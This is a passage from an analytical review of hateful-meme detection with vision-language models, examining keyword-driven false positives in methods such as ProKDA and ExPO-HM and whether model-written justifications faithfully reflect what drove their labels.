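Nearly all of ProKDA's improvement comes from detecting more hateful memes. It flags about as many harmless memes as the zero-shot model. That is still useful, because catching more hate often means flagging more harmless posts too. But harmless memes with "Muslims" or "Jewish" could be flagged much more often than harmless memes overall, and Xu and colleagues didn't measure this. Their error analysis also covers only hateful memes that the model missed.

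The final stage could reduce keyword errors. One of the printed memes with uncertain predictions is harmless but contains misleading sensitive words, so extra training on such examples might stop the model from relying on those words. But the stage leaves out confident predictions, so it can't help with keyword errors among them.

The background explanations could have the opposite effect. GPT-4o is instructed to find knowledge that explains a meme's "hateful implication", even though the dataset includes harmless memes. For a harmless joke about Islamic food, the query might return an article on Islamophobia, and Qwen2.5-VL would learn to associate the joke with hate. The correct label in the same training example should limit this effect. Comparing false positives on memes that contain group names before and after this stage would test for it.

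### Does the written reason show the real reason?

A moderator can use a model's justification to check whether its decision was wrong. If the model writes that it flagged a meme for insulting Jewish people, for example, the moderator can check whether the meme contains an insult. But the justification doesn't show what caused the wrong decision, so it can't replace SHAP or a word swap for finding keyword errors.

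In Chowdhury and colleagues' prompt, the label comes before the justification. These models generate text in order, so the justification can't have influenced the label. ProKDA uses separate prompts for its explanations and decisions, so the explanations can't have influenced the decisions either. ExPO-HM writes the explanation first, so the explanation could influence the decision.

Models can also give a poor reason for a correct label. GPT-4o mini flagged a racist meme about Black children, but its justification cited a harmless phrase about white people and did not mention the racist line. ExPO-HM correctly flagged a meme that labels a picture of dogs "a group of men", but its explanation partly cited prejudice against animals.

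Bandyopadhyay and colleagues used a consistency check to test explanations from GPT-3.5 and LLaVA-1.6-34B. They asked each model whether a meme was offensive, then asked it to rewrite the text to reverse the answer. They gave the rewritten meme to the same model in a new conversation. For LLaVA, they painted the new text onto the picture, while GPT-3.5 received a written description of the image.

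A model that can correctly identify what determined its answer should be able to change the text so that the label reverses. The paper shows two cases for each model in which the label stayed the same. Because of these failures and earlier research, the paper studies a classifier with built-in concepts instead of relying on a model's own explanations.

They don't report how often the check failed, so the four examples can't show how unreliable the explanations are in general. A failure could also occur because the model identified the right reason but wrote a poor replacement, or because its answers may vary between conversations. Passing the check would be weak evidence too, since a model could reverse the label by replacing the whole text with "have a nice day", without knowing which word had mattered.

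In *ExPO-HM*, human raters instead judged whether each explanation supported the decision and how helpful it was. ExPO-HM's explanations supported the decision in 100% of cases, compared with 96% for ordinary GRPO, and scored 2.2 for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.6. But an explanation can support a decision and still be false. For example, "The text insults Jewish people" supports the label "hateful" even if the text contains no insult.

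The model might have been just as certain without the explanation, so low entropy after an explanation doesn't show that it mattered. Mei and colleagues could test this by replacing a meme's explanation with one written for another meme. If the label never changed, the explanation would probably have little influence on the decision.

For the "Jewish" meme, replacing the word would be more informative than reading the models' justifications. If LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku stopped flagging the meme only when "Jewish" was removed, the word would explain the flags better than the derogatory language both models described.
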